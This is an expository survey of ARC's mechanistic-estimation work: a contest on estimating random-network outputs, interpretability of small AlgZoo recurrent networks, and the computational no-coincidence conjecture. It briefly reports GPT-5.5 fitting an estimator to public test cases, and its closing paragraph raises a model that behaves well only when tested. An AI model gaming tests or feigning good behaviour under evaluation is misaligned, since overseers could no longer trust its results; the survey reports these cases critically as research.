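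Most of what is known about the methods in Phase 1 comes from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), which a contestant compiled with the help of a language model. This survey covers only the contestants who published their methods, and many of the best didn't. It describes cumulant propagation and its relatives as "closed as a competitor", because their scores stopped improving at around 900 billionths, worse than plain sampling. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes a typical case. Its author started with an analytic estimator exactly as accurate as ARC's covariance example, failed to improve it, and switched to a sampler that scored 23 times better.

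The successful published entries mostly chose their inputs more carefully than random sampling does. These networks have no biases, so doubling an input doubles the output. An estimator can therefore average over the input's length exactly and only has to approximate the average over its direction. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) uses this fact. *Fixed grid of directions instead of random sampling* gives a plain-language explanation of the next step, replacing the random directions with a fixed set spread evenly over the sphere. Several teams arrived at the same set of 66,048 directions, which consists of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes, with each axis used in both directions.

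The contestant kaileh57 calculated that this set has an expected error about a third lower than that of the same number of random directions taken in opposite pairs. kaileh57 also gave a computer-checked proof that, in an idealised model of very wide networks with 32 layers, no fixed set of that size with non-negative weights can do more than about 0.02% better.

None of this requires information about the particular network, but other parts of the leading entries do use its weights. Team SOX first ran a quick calculation to predict which neurons would almost always be off or almost always be on, then sampled only the rest. Team Puffi's main entry estimates cumulants through the first nine layers, compares them with the averages from its fixed directions, and uses the difference to correct the final answer. The team measured a 17.6% reduction in final error from this correction. The best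 published entries in Phase 1 were therefore hybrids that relied mainly on sampling or something close to it.

ednacob's squared error was about five times lower than that of the entries with fixed directions. If kaileh57's result carries over to the real networks, the method must be more than a fixed set of directions. jamesrahenry guesses that it adjusts the weight given to each direction to suit the network, but ednacob hadn't published anything by the time of the survey.

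### A third-order entry in Phase 2

*Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, is the most detailed account of a Phase 2 method. The entry starts from ARC's third-order algorithm, which would have taken 3.7 times the budget on these networks, so its estimate would have been scored as a row of zeros. A full table of third cumulants for 1,024 neurons has over a billion entries. ARC's algorithm avoids building this table by storing a separate compressed contribution from each layer and carrying every contribution forward through all later layers.

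504aldo made this affordable in several steps:

1. Rearranging the algebra reduced the work for each contribution from about seven large matrix multiplications per layer to four, without changing the answer. The entry now used half the budget and had a squared error of 45 billionths.
2. Tracking fourth cumulants in full would have cost almost the whole budget. 504aldo found that the important part is nearly proportional to the covariances, so one fitted number per layer can stand in for it. This halved the error to 23 billionths.
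3. Contributions from early layers become simpler as they move through the network. Storing the older ones in 384 dimensions, and the oldest in 224, lowered the cost to 37% of the budget.
4. A faster way of multiplying matrices, along with other engineering, lowered it to 25%.

All figures are 504aldo's own, though the scores come from the official grader. The post also lists 25 ideas that failed. For example, keeping only the four or five most recent contributions makes the error at least six times larger, and ignoring the skew of the distributions at the last layer makes it ten times larger. Combining the method with sampling didn't help, because the sampler's variance needed to fall by a factor of at least 33 and the best available trick reduced it by a factor of 1.5. An earlier Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), did improve by blending three parts covariance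 propagation with one part sampling, but its score of 304 billionths was far behind.

504aldo doesn't know what the leaders are doing. Their entries have slightly lower errors and use about 15% of the budget, which is roughly what 504aldo's entry would use if the older contributions used none of it. 504aldo's tenth-place entry is mechanistic, but the top entries may not be. Even so, 504aldo's entry alone beats plain sampling by a factor of about 220.

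### Why depth makes the difference

The results of the two phases are compatible, because AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower after Phase 1 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The Phase 2 results are good evidence that these methods can beat sampling on some networks, but the organisers chose a network shape that suits the methods. In the warm-up, which had only eight layers, the leading entries also appear to have built on ARC's third-order method.

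The compute budget doesn't explain the reversal. It covers about 65,000 runs in both phases, and ARC's third-order algorithm went from needing roughly 1.9 times the budget to needing 3.7 times. Phase 2 bans computation outside the official FLOP counter, which Phase 1 counted against the budget according to how long it took. This change closes some loopholes but gives cumulant methods no obvious advantage.

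The cumulant methods became more accurate in Phase 2. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2, so by ARC's (L/n)ᴷ conjecture the third-order error should be 8³ = 512 times smaller. Team Puffi's comparison implies an error of about 12,000 billionths for ARC's third-order method in Phase 1. 504aldo's version had an error of 45 billionths in Phase 2, which is about 270 times smaller. These measurements come from different teams, so the agreement is only rough. If we ignore compute, the same basic method went from 18 times worse than sampling with the full budget to 27 times better.

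The error builds up because each layer's calculation starts from the previous layer's approximation. The contestant hyojun_kwon found that an error in the estimated means passes through each later layer at almost its full size. If every layer added an equal error in the same direction, doubling the depth would quadruple the squared error. For ARC's third-order method at width 256, hyojun_kwon measured the squared error growing by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 over three successive doublings from 4 layers to 32, so deeper layers also seem to add larger errors. One likely reason, which Team SOX found, is that neurons close to their threshold increasingly switch on and off together in later layers. Estimates that treat each neuron separately don't account for this.

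Sampling avoids the problem because every run sends a real input through the real network. With the same number of runs, its error was lower on the 32-layer networks than on the 16-layer ones.

Repairing the approximation one layer at a time is difficult because the errors in a well-tuned estimator partly cancel, and fixing one can leave others uncancelled. When the contestant trim_qewas replaced the estimated variances with the true ones, the final estimate got 8.5 times worse.

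trim_qewas also tested how well an estimator would do if someone simply gave it the right statistics. With the true means and covariances at every layer, it would have scored 55 billionths. With each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants as well, it would have scored about 8, less than half of ednacob's winning 18. jamesrahenry took this to mean that cumulants couldn't reach first place, but that comparison was with higher-placed entries that later disappeared from the board. I read the result differently. The cumulants seem to contain enough information to win Phase 1, and what nobody has published is an affordable way to calculate them accurately through 32 layers.

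### Explanation or efficient estimation?

The main prizes are for efficient estimation, so a contestant can win one with a better set of inputs and no understanding of random networks. Team Puffi therefore made one submission for the score and another, mechanistic one for the algorithmic prize. In *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, the team admits that the mechanistic submission did "not do great", although it had less than a quarter of the error of ARC's third-order method on the team's test networks.

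The algorithmic prize comes closer to rewarding explanation, though a good write-up may explain how an estimator works without explaining a network. The prize goes to the entry that most advances ARC's research on mechanistic estimation, judged on both the score and the ideas in the write-up. AIcrowd's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* require each write-up to describe a specific graded entry, so contestants can't win with a theory they haven't tested.

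504aldo's entry shows how hard it is to separate deduction from the weights and generalization from observed behaviour. It deduces most of its answer from the weights, and the failed variations show which statistics matter. Yet the step that halved the error depends on a proportionality that 504aldo found by fitting data from eight networks. Nobody has derived it, and 504aldo labels the language model's explanation of it "not validated". The grader scores a fitted constant the same as a derived one. Under ARC's informal rule against generalizing from observed behaviour, applying a constant fitted on eight networks to new ones is borderline at best.

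Contestants could also lower their scores in other ways. Two Phase 1 entries with scores of about 1.5 and 0.1 billionths were missing from the final public rescore, and no published technique could explain their scores. The contestant mliston reported that the FLOP counter counted only half the operations in certain matrix products, and withdrew an entry that had benefited from this.

AI systems did much of the work. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote all of 504aldo's code, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. keenanpepper listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author of an estimator trained on about 500,000 networks, but later found that the estimator's central component used 61% of the compute and had almost no effect on the answer. Another contestant, violeta, reported that GPT-5.5 had fitted an estimator to the public test cases, and that a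 second language model had caught this in an audit.

ARC encouraged this, partly to find out how far language models can get by improving a well-defined score. It wasn't sure it could draw general lessons from entries written mainly by AI. 504aldo's post is a modest reason for optimism, since other contestants understood it well enough to build on it. One of them changed a single setting in the matrix multiplication and improved the score by about 3.5%. However, any such lessons are about random weights, and no entry in either phase had to account for anything a network had learned.

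## Recurrent networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The contest used networks with random weights. In January 2026, ARC published AlgZoo, a set of test cases with trained weights, in a post by Jacob Hilton. AlgZoo contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, in four families, each trained on a different algorithmic task. The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put a lot of effort into one with 432 parameters but has failed to fully understand it.

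Both belong to the family of networks that ARC has studied longest, which find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 0.5, 2.0, 1.2, 0.7, the answer is the third position. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For ARC, explaining such a network means deducing from its weights how often it gives the right answer.

### How the networks read a sequence

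A recurrent network reads one number at a time and keeps a short list of activations, called the hidden state, as its memory. It uses the same weights at every step:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

scores = W_oh hₙ

Here xₜ is the number the network reads at step t, counting from 0, and n is the sequence length. With d hidden neurons, W_hi holds the d weights that multiply the new number, and W_hh is the d by d matrix that multiplies the old state. After the last number, W_oh turns the state into a score for each of the n positions, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. The network has d + d² + nd parameters.

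| Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

Each step feeds the next, so the network's effective depth equals the length of the sequence. This depth greatly affects how hard the network is to explain.

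### The ten-parameter network

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. Let Δ be the score of the second position minus the score of the first. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ > x₁ and negative when x₁ > x₀.

ARC first rescaled the neurons. Multiplying a neuron's output by a positive number and dividing the weights that read it by the same number leaves the network's answers unchanged. After rescaling, one neuron (A) receives each new number with weight +1 and the other (B) receives it with weight −1. The signs and sizes of the other weights then give these rules:

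after x₀: A = ReLU(x₀), B = ReLU(−x₀)

after x₁: A′ = ReLU(x₁ − pA + qB), B′ = ReLU(−x₁ + rA − sB)

Δ = bB′ − aA′

All six letters stand for positive numbers. The weights p and s are at most 1, and q and r are at least 1.

Suppose x₀ is positive, so A = x₀ and B = 0. Then A′ is on when x₁ is above px₀, and B′ is on when x₁ is below rx₀. This gives three regions, with a different linear formula in each:

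| Second number | Neurons on at the end | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Below px₀ | B | b(rx₀ − x₁) |
| Between px₀ and rx₀ | A and B | (ap + br)x₀ − (a + b)x₁ |
| Above rx₀ | A | a(px₀ − x₁) |

When x₁ is below px₀, it is also below x₀, and Δ is correctly positive. When x₁ is above rx₀, it is also above x₀, and Δ is correctly negative. Mistakes can happen only when both neurons are on. That region contains the line x₀ = x₁, and Δ changes sign exactly on the line only if ap + br = a + b. A negative x₀ gives three more regions of the same kind, with q and s in place of p and r. The network can make mistakes in two of the six regions.

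In both of those regions, the trained network's coefficients for x₀ and x₁ agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The line where Δ changes sign is therefore tilted away from the line x₀ = x₁ by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network gives the wrong answer for every pair in the thin wedge between the two lines. Plotted as points, pairs of bell-curve numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the two wedges' share of a full circle:

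2 × (1/4,096) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This estimate is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network. The deduction takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. Calculating the coefficients more precisely would make the estimate exact, apart from rounding.

ARC also scored the explanation by surprise accounting:

- Rescaling the neurons works for any network of this kind, so it costs nothing.
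- The signs of the ten parameters, and whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1, cost 14 bits.
- Checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one neuron on costs 4 bits.
- The near-equality in the other two regions costs 11 bits each, or 22 bits.

The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains. The 4 bits look redundant, because when only one neuron is on, the ratio of the two coefficients is p, q, r or s, and ARC had already compared those weights with 1. Without them the total would be 36 bits, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

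The limit for full understanding is the number of bits of optimization that went into this network, which nobody has measured. ARC argues that training probably had to bring the coefficients together to get such a low error rate, so training produced the most unlikely coincidences. This is plausible for such a small network, but it is ARC's judgement rather than the result of a calculation.

The analysis also shows how to build a better network. Setting p, q, r and s to 1 eliminates the two troublesome regions. With output weights of 1 and −1, Δ is then 2(x₀ − x₁) for every input, and the accuracy is 100%.

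### Why region-by-region checking doesn't scale

ARC describes this analysis as "pretty 'brute force'" because, after a little work to reduce the number of checks, it goes through the linear regions one at a time. This works for six regions, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and takes ten steps, so there are 2¹⁶⁰ conceivable patterns of neurons being on or off. Only a small fraction of them can occur, but that would still be far too many to explain one by one. If each weight takes 32 bits, all 432 weights take under 14,000 bits, so the optimization that selected them can't exceed that number of bits. An explanation that used just one bit for each of 20,000 regions would therefore be too long to count as full understanding. Checking a huge number of regions would also take longer than sampling, so explaining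 the network region by region fails by both of ARC's standards.

The 32-parameter network already has enough depth that ARC wouldn't accept a purely brute-force explanation of it. Instead, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the computation and the surprise. The hand-built two-neuron network has a simple symmetry. If both inputs change sign, neurons A and B swap roles and everything else stays the same, so checking the regions for positive x₀ also covers negative x₀. A trained network has such symmetries only approximately, so treating them as exact introduces some error.

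ARC produced two estimates of the 32-parameter network's accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and so use different amounts of compute. To test them, ARC added noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over many altered copies. The estimates did about as well as sampling with the same compute. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the 10-parameter network.

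This is a real but small success on trained weights. Sampling did much worse on the ten-parameter network but about as well on the 32-parameter one, so most of the advantage over sampling disappeared when the network gained two neurons and one more input number.

### Neurons that track the maximum

For the 432-parameter network, which Zihao Chen trained and first analysed, ARC looked for meaningful quantities in the hidden state. It found five neurons that depend almost entirely on one another and on the new number. After rescaling, their update rules are approximately as follows, where N₂ is the value of neuron 2 from the previous step, and so on:

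neuron 2: ReLU(N₂ + N₄)

neuron 4: ReLU(x − N₂ − N₄)

neuron 6: ReLU(N₂ − x)

neuron 7: ReLU(N₂ + N₄ − x)

neuron 1: ReLU(N₂ + N₄ + N₆ − N₇ − x)

The values of neurons 2 and 4 add up to the running maximum, R, which is the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. Suppose that N₂ + N₄ = R before the network reads a new number x. Neuron 2 then becomes R, and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − R), which is the amount by which x exceeds R, or 0 if it doesn't. Their sum is the new maximum. Since the sum is also correct at the start, when everything is 0, it is correct after every step.

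Neuron 7 becomes ReLU(R − x), the gap between the new maximum and the latest number. Neuron 6 computes almost the same thing, but it reads only neuron 2, which is one step out of date, so its maximum leaves out the number just before the latest one.

Neuron 1 combines all four. The difference N₆ − N₇ turns the full maximum into a maximum that leaves out one number. By the time neuron 1 uses this difference, the network has read another number, so neuron 1 leaves out the number two places before the latest. ARC calls such quantities leave-one-out maxima.

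The rules give these values for the sequence 0.5, 2.0, 1.2, 0.7:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

At the end, adding the latest number back to neuron 7 gives 1.3 + 0.7 = 2.0, the overall maximum. Doing the same for neuron 1 gives 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, the maximum without the 2.0. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. The two neurons therefore carry the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest.

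ARC extended this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. Part of its remaining error may arise because each maximum includes 0, which hides the second-largest number when that number is negative. This happens about 1.1% of the time with ten random numbers.

### What the explanation leaves out

The five neurons above were readable because most of their incoming weights are close to zero. Most of the 11 neurons that ARC did not explain have many substantial connections, so the same approach doesn't work on them.

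ARC also can't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one. The hand-built network has 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, so they can't match one to one. The trained network must either combine quantities that the hand-built network computes in separate neurons or do part of the task differently. The hand-built network is also more accurate, so it shows a good way to do the task but doesn't explain the trained network's mistakes. The GPT-2 names circuit had the same weakness.

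Finally, ARC's derivation treats weights close to 1 or 0 as exactly 1 or 0 and doesn't track the resulting errors. These errors matter more for neurons that depend on many others. For example, if the four neurons that feed neuron 1 were each off by 0.05, neuron 1 could be off by 0.2. That is enough to change the answer when the second-largest and third-largest numbers are close together.

For these reasons, ARC has no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy and calls its explanation incomplete. A paper that described the five neurons and tested them by ablation could easily seem like a successful circuit analysis. Having to produce a numerical estimate makes it much harder to overlook the other 11 neurons.

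### The open challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights and matches random sampling in squared error for the same compute. An estimate for one network could be close by luck, so ARC wants the error averaged over many networks. The easier way is to add enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, as Gabriel Wu did with the largest-number network. Averaging over networks trained from different random seeds is better but takes more work. AlgZoo includes five more networks with the same architecture, and a good method should work on those too.

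Sampling is hard to beat here because one run of the network takes only 2,880 multiplications. The typical error in the estimated accuracy is about 2 percentage points with 100 random inputs and about 0.2 points with 10,000. Running 10,000 inputs takes under 30 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

Assuming the network works as intended gives an accuracy estimate of 100%, which is 4.7 points too high. That is the typical error from sampling about 20 inputs. Using the hand-built network's accuracy of 99% as the estimate would be about as good as sampling 33 inputs. To do better, a method has to predict how often the network fails, which means explaining its flaws as well as its algorithm.

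ARC expects a solution to combine the search for meaningful quantities with the symmetry-based checking that worked on the 32-parameter network, mostly by algorithm instead of by hand. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo networks. Fully understanding them, as judged by surprise accounting, would be even harder.

The post appeared during a debate about how ambitious interpretability should be. ARC argues that fully understanding such networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a language model may find the second-largest number by a different and more orderly mechanism than a network that has to fit everything into 16 neurons. But it would be surprising if a method that fails on 432 parameters worked on billions,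 and nobody has shown such a method working on any trained network of intermediate size.

### Attempts by readers

Two readers of the post published partial analyses. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, looking at what each receives from the previous hidden state before the new number comes in. The reader found that a simple formula fits these values well:

a(δ) × M + b(δ) × max(S, 0)

M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is the number of steps since the largest appeared. Each neuron has its own coefficients a and b, which change with δ. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation overall, and about 95% in some subsets of the data.

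ARC's derivation already implies a formula of this kind for neurons 1, 6 and 7. A leave-one-out maximum equals M unless the missing number is the largest, in which case it equals S, or 0 if S is negative. The main addition is therefore the formula for neuron 8. The reader had only a partial account of how the weights produce the coefficients, had not studied ten of the other neurons, and didn't know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

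Martin Keane worked on that last problem. Disabling almost any neuron sharply reduced accuracy, so the network has no small circuit to separate from the rest. But when Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%. The network's mistakes therefore seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers.

Keane found that when the network has only two numbers to follow, its hidden state moves along a spiral at each step. The output weights convert the angle it has reached into a position. The main spiral has the same shape whether the largest or the second-largest number comes first, so the network needs another signal to distinguish the two orders. Keane identified a shift in the hidden state, about a quarter as large as the main spiral, that lowers the score of the largest number's position and raises the score of the second-largest's.

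Hilton asked in reply whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. He thought Keane was getting close, but said that Keane would have to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in the network's behaviour. An interpretability researcher might accept a spiral that shows up reliably in the data as a finding, but ARC's standard also requires deriving it from the weights.

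Keane then made some progress toward this. After a large number arrives, the pattern of neurons that are on or off is quite stable. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either passes its input through or blocks it, so all the remaining steps reduce to a single matrix. There is one matrix for each ordered pair of positions of the two largest numbers, which makes 90 for a sequence of ten. Using these matrices is much simpler than following every possible pattern.

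The matrices themselves are also simple. Three directions account for 94% to 98% of the variation in the output scores when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87% to 93% when the second-largest comes first. The largest eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly a matrix amplifies its input, is between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number comes first and between 1.37 and 2.91 in the other order.

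Keane wasn't sure that this calculation was what Hilton had asked for. It includes only the two largest numbers, so it isn't yet an estimate of accuracy. Used as one, it would predict 100%, because the network makes no mistakes when given only those two numbers. That prediction is no better than an estimate from sampling about 20 inputs. A full estimate would have to include the other eight numbers, perhaps as noise that passes through the same matrices, and allow for the noise switching some neurons on or off.

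As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that meets the challenge. In May, Wu and colleagues still listed trained networks as a key open problem for mechanistic estimation. They suspect that a solution will need the record of training to identify which structure training put into the weights. If they are right, researchers who start from AlgZoo's finished weights may lack information they need, and their failure would be only weak evidence that no good explanation exists.

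## Whether short explanations exist and can be found

Nobody has met the AlgZoo challenge, perhaps because the 432-parameter network has no short explanation, or perhaps because it has one that nobody can find. Similarly, when a compact proof gives only a loose bound, a tighter compact proof may not exist, or it may exist but be too hard to find.

ARC bases its confidence that explanations exist on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. He asked why mathematicians believe unproved statements, such as that every digit appears equally often in π, and answered with the no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, someone should be able to explain why, though perhaps not to prove it. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common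 than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but their only proof assumes strong, unproved forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Gowers's principle is too vague to test. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated a precise version in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in 2025 in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

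It concerns reversible circuits, whose input can always be recovered from their output, that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. Each gate reads three bits and outputs three, and never gives two inputs the same output. ARC suggests drawing a random circuit by stacking n² layers of n gates, wiring them randomly, and choosing each gate from the 40,320 reversible rules for three bits.

The unlikely property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this kind. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros, so there should be about 2ⁿ such cases. The chance that there are none is

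(1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 20, about a million cases should occur, and the chance of none is a decimal point followed by some 455,000 zeros.

Some circuits have the property anyway because of their structure. A circuit that flips every bit turns n zeros into n ones, for instance. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that explains it, and that the explanation is short. More exactly, there is an algorithm V, called the verifier, which receives a circuit and an advice string and runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size), such that:

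1. For every circuit with the property, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The advice string plays the part of the explanation.

### Why the verifier may be wrong

The second condition stops V from accepting every circuit, but it still lets V accept some that lack the property. ARC gives an example of why the condition has to allow this. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only the middle n bits then affect whether the output ends in zeros, so there are 2ⁿ cases to consider, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing such an output. On average we should expect one, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%.

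Some of these circuits have the property by chance, and V has to accept them. V cannot quickly tell them from the others, so it should accept any circuit that leaves those bits alone. Most of the circuits it accepts this way will lack the property, but they are so rare among random circuits that accepting them uses little of the 1% allowance. V therefore only has to recognize structure that could produce the property. Hilton suggests that V could start by counting the gates of each type and immediately flag any circuit with unusual proportions as possibly structured.

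This makes the conjecture much weaker than one that required proofs. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short certificate that is quick to check, and coNP is the class where every "no" has one. Whether a circuit has the property is a coNP question, because a single input that violates the property certifies a "no".

Deciding whether a reversible circuit has the property is also as hard as any problem in coNP. Given any circuit with a one-bit output, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. The new circuit leaves all three blocks unchanged if the original outputs 1 on x, and flips every bit of z if the original outputs 0. It has the property exactly when the original never outputs 1, and deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is a standard coNP-complete problem.

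If V could never accept a circuit without the property, every circuit with the property would have a short certificate too, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, believe that the two classes differ. A compact proof is a short certificate that is never wrong, so if NP and coNP differ, some circuits have the property but no short proof of it, in any system where proofs are quick to check. The conjecture allows these circuits to have short heuristic explanations instead.

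### What would refute the conjecture

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every possible verifier fails. A commenter argued that nobody could give a counterexample, because the proof that some family of circuits has the property could serve as the advice. Neyman replied that someone might prove that each verifier misses some circuit without identifying the circuit.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a follow-up post by a reader, points out that disproving the conjecture would also show that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. The post's author is nevertheless inclined to think the conjecture is false. A proof that it is true seems no closer. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle whether the conjecture is true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has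 the property by chance.

The conjecture could also fail because the property it concerns is not rare, in which case Hilton says ARC would have to abandon the present version. ARC's first attempt was about circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could check that well enough without advice by trying a few random inputs. Another attempt, about counting triangles in graphs, was true but too simple to be interesting.

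ARC's experiments provide a little direct evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that small random circuits with the property had very obvious structure. But the conjecture covers every circuit with the property, and a random sample could easily miss any exceptions.

Sceptics in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle* argued that most mathematical facts are true for no particular reason. For example, a program may stop after exactly 100 steps, and running it may be the only way to find that out. Hilton replied that the principle doesn't cover such facts. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility with a 1% chance, there are 1,024 such possibilities, and about ten will occur by chance. The circuit property is far less likely. For n = 20, the number of possible circuits has fewer than 70,000 digits, but the property's probability has 455,000 zeros after the decimal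 point, so no circuit should have it by luck. This answers the sceptics' examples but doesn't establish the principle. According to one of ARC's replies, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

### A version for random neural networks

ARC is interested in circuits only as a stand-in for neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) try to state the conjecture for networks directly in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They first needed a kind of random network whose outputs on different inputs are nearly unrelated, because otherwise nobody could calculate how rare a property is.

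They prove that whether a wide random network behaves this way depends on its activation function, which must be nonlinear and average zero over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. Tanh, an S-shaped curve through the origin, meets both conditions. ReLU averages 0.399, so it qualifies only if one subtracts 0.399 from its output.

Their formula for the correlation between the network's responses to two inputs shows why. For two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.50, it gives:

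| Activation function | After 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1 |
| ReLU minus 0.399 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0 |

A positive average pushes the activations for every input in the same direction, so a deep ReLU network ends up responding similarly to all inputs. Removing the average makes the correlation between activations for different inputs decay exponentially with depth.

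Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The property is that no input of +1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. The two conditions on the verifier stay the same.

As stated, however, this property doesn't seem to be rare. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making every output negative, so we should expect one input to do so on average. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have the property. V would have to accept all of these, so it couldn't reject 99% of random networks. The statement looks easy to fix, for example by requiring that no input makes the first half of the outputs all negative.

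A harder problem is that the outputs are only nearly independent. The remaining dependence is exponentially small for random reversible circuits, but for networks Dunbar and Aaronson prove only that it shrinks polynomially, and they say a better bound may require exponentially wide networks. A slight dependence could matter when a property involves 2ⁿ inputs at once. Their proof also relies on an approximation that drops smaller terms.

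Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. Their theorem describes how random networks behave. It doesn't show that unusual networks have explanations, and it doesn't cover training.

### Explanations that nobody can find

Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that advice of polynomial length exists. That length could be the square of the circuit's size, and advice that long would be useless for a network with billions of weights. However, ARC believes that a length roughly proportional to the circuit's size is enough.

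Cryptography gives a strong reason to doubt that anyone could always find the advice. Most cryptographers believe that some form of obfuscation can rewrite any program so that its code reveals practically nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore ways to do this with reversible circuits, by making small random changes that preserve the circuit's function.

Suppose someone obfuscated the circuit that flips every bit. A record of the changes would be good advice, because V could undo them one by one and recognize the original. Someone who had only the obfuscated circuit might have no feasible way to find that record.

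Mike Winer of ARC accepts that if a network's weights were obfuscated like this, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, as in the "train and explain" version of its sampling principle.

A short explanation may also take too long to use. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. That description is very short, but using it means repeating the whole training run. ARC tentatively suggests supplying a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

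The most thorough criticism of these plans comes from Matolcsi, who left the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2025 and then published three posts on the difficulties he saw. ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends them. Matolcsi estimates about a 0% chance that ARC's full plan works, and says his former colleagues usually estimate 10% to 20%.

He has some doubts that explanations always exist. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every multiple of 4, there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. If we treat the pairs of rows as unrelated, large grids of this kind shouldn't exist. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues couldn't find a simple reason for it. ARC has to hold that the conjecture is false or that there is a reason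 nobody has found yet.

But Matolcsi worries more about finding explanations. In his second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he compares a strong chess network with minimax, an algorithm that picks a move by searching every possible continuation. The two often choose the same move, surely not by coincidence. Yet he can't imagine how anyone would match the network's activations to the steps of a search that takes exponential time.

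ARC also faces a practical obstacle. If the explanation has to grow alongside the network, ARC must be involved from the start of training. Companies often only refine a model they trained earlier, and Matolcsi says ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new one from scratch.

### Empirical regularities

Matolcsi's biggest fear concerns what a network learns from real data. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of a fact about American politics, which no one could deduce by analyzing the weights. He calls such facts empirical regularities, and an explanation of the network has to take them as given.

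But an explanation can't take everything as given. Suppose a model behaves well whenever a tester asks it to. If we treat this as one more fact the model learned from the data, the explanation will never show that the model is only pretending. Matolcsi sees no clear line between this case and the "Barack Obama" case.

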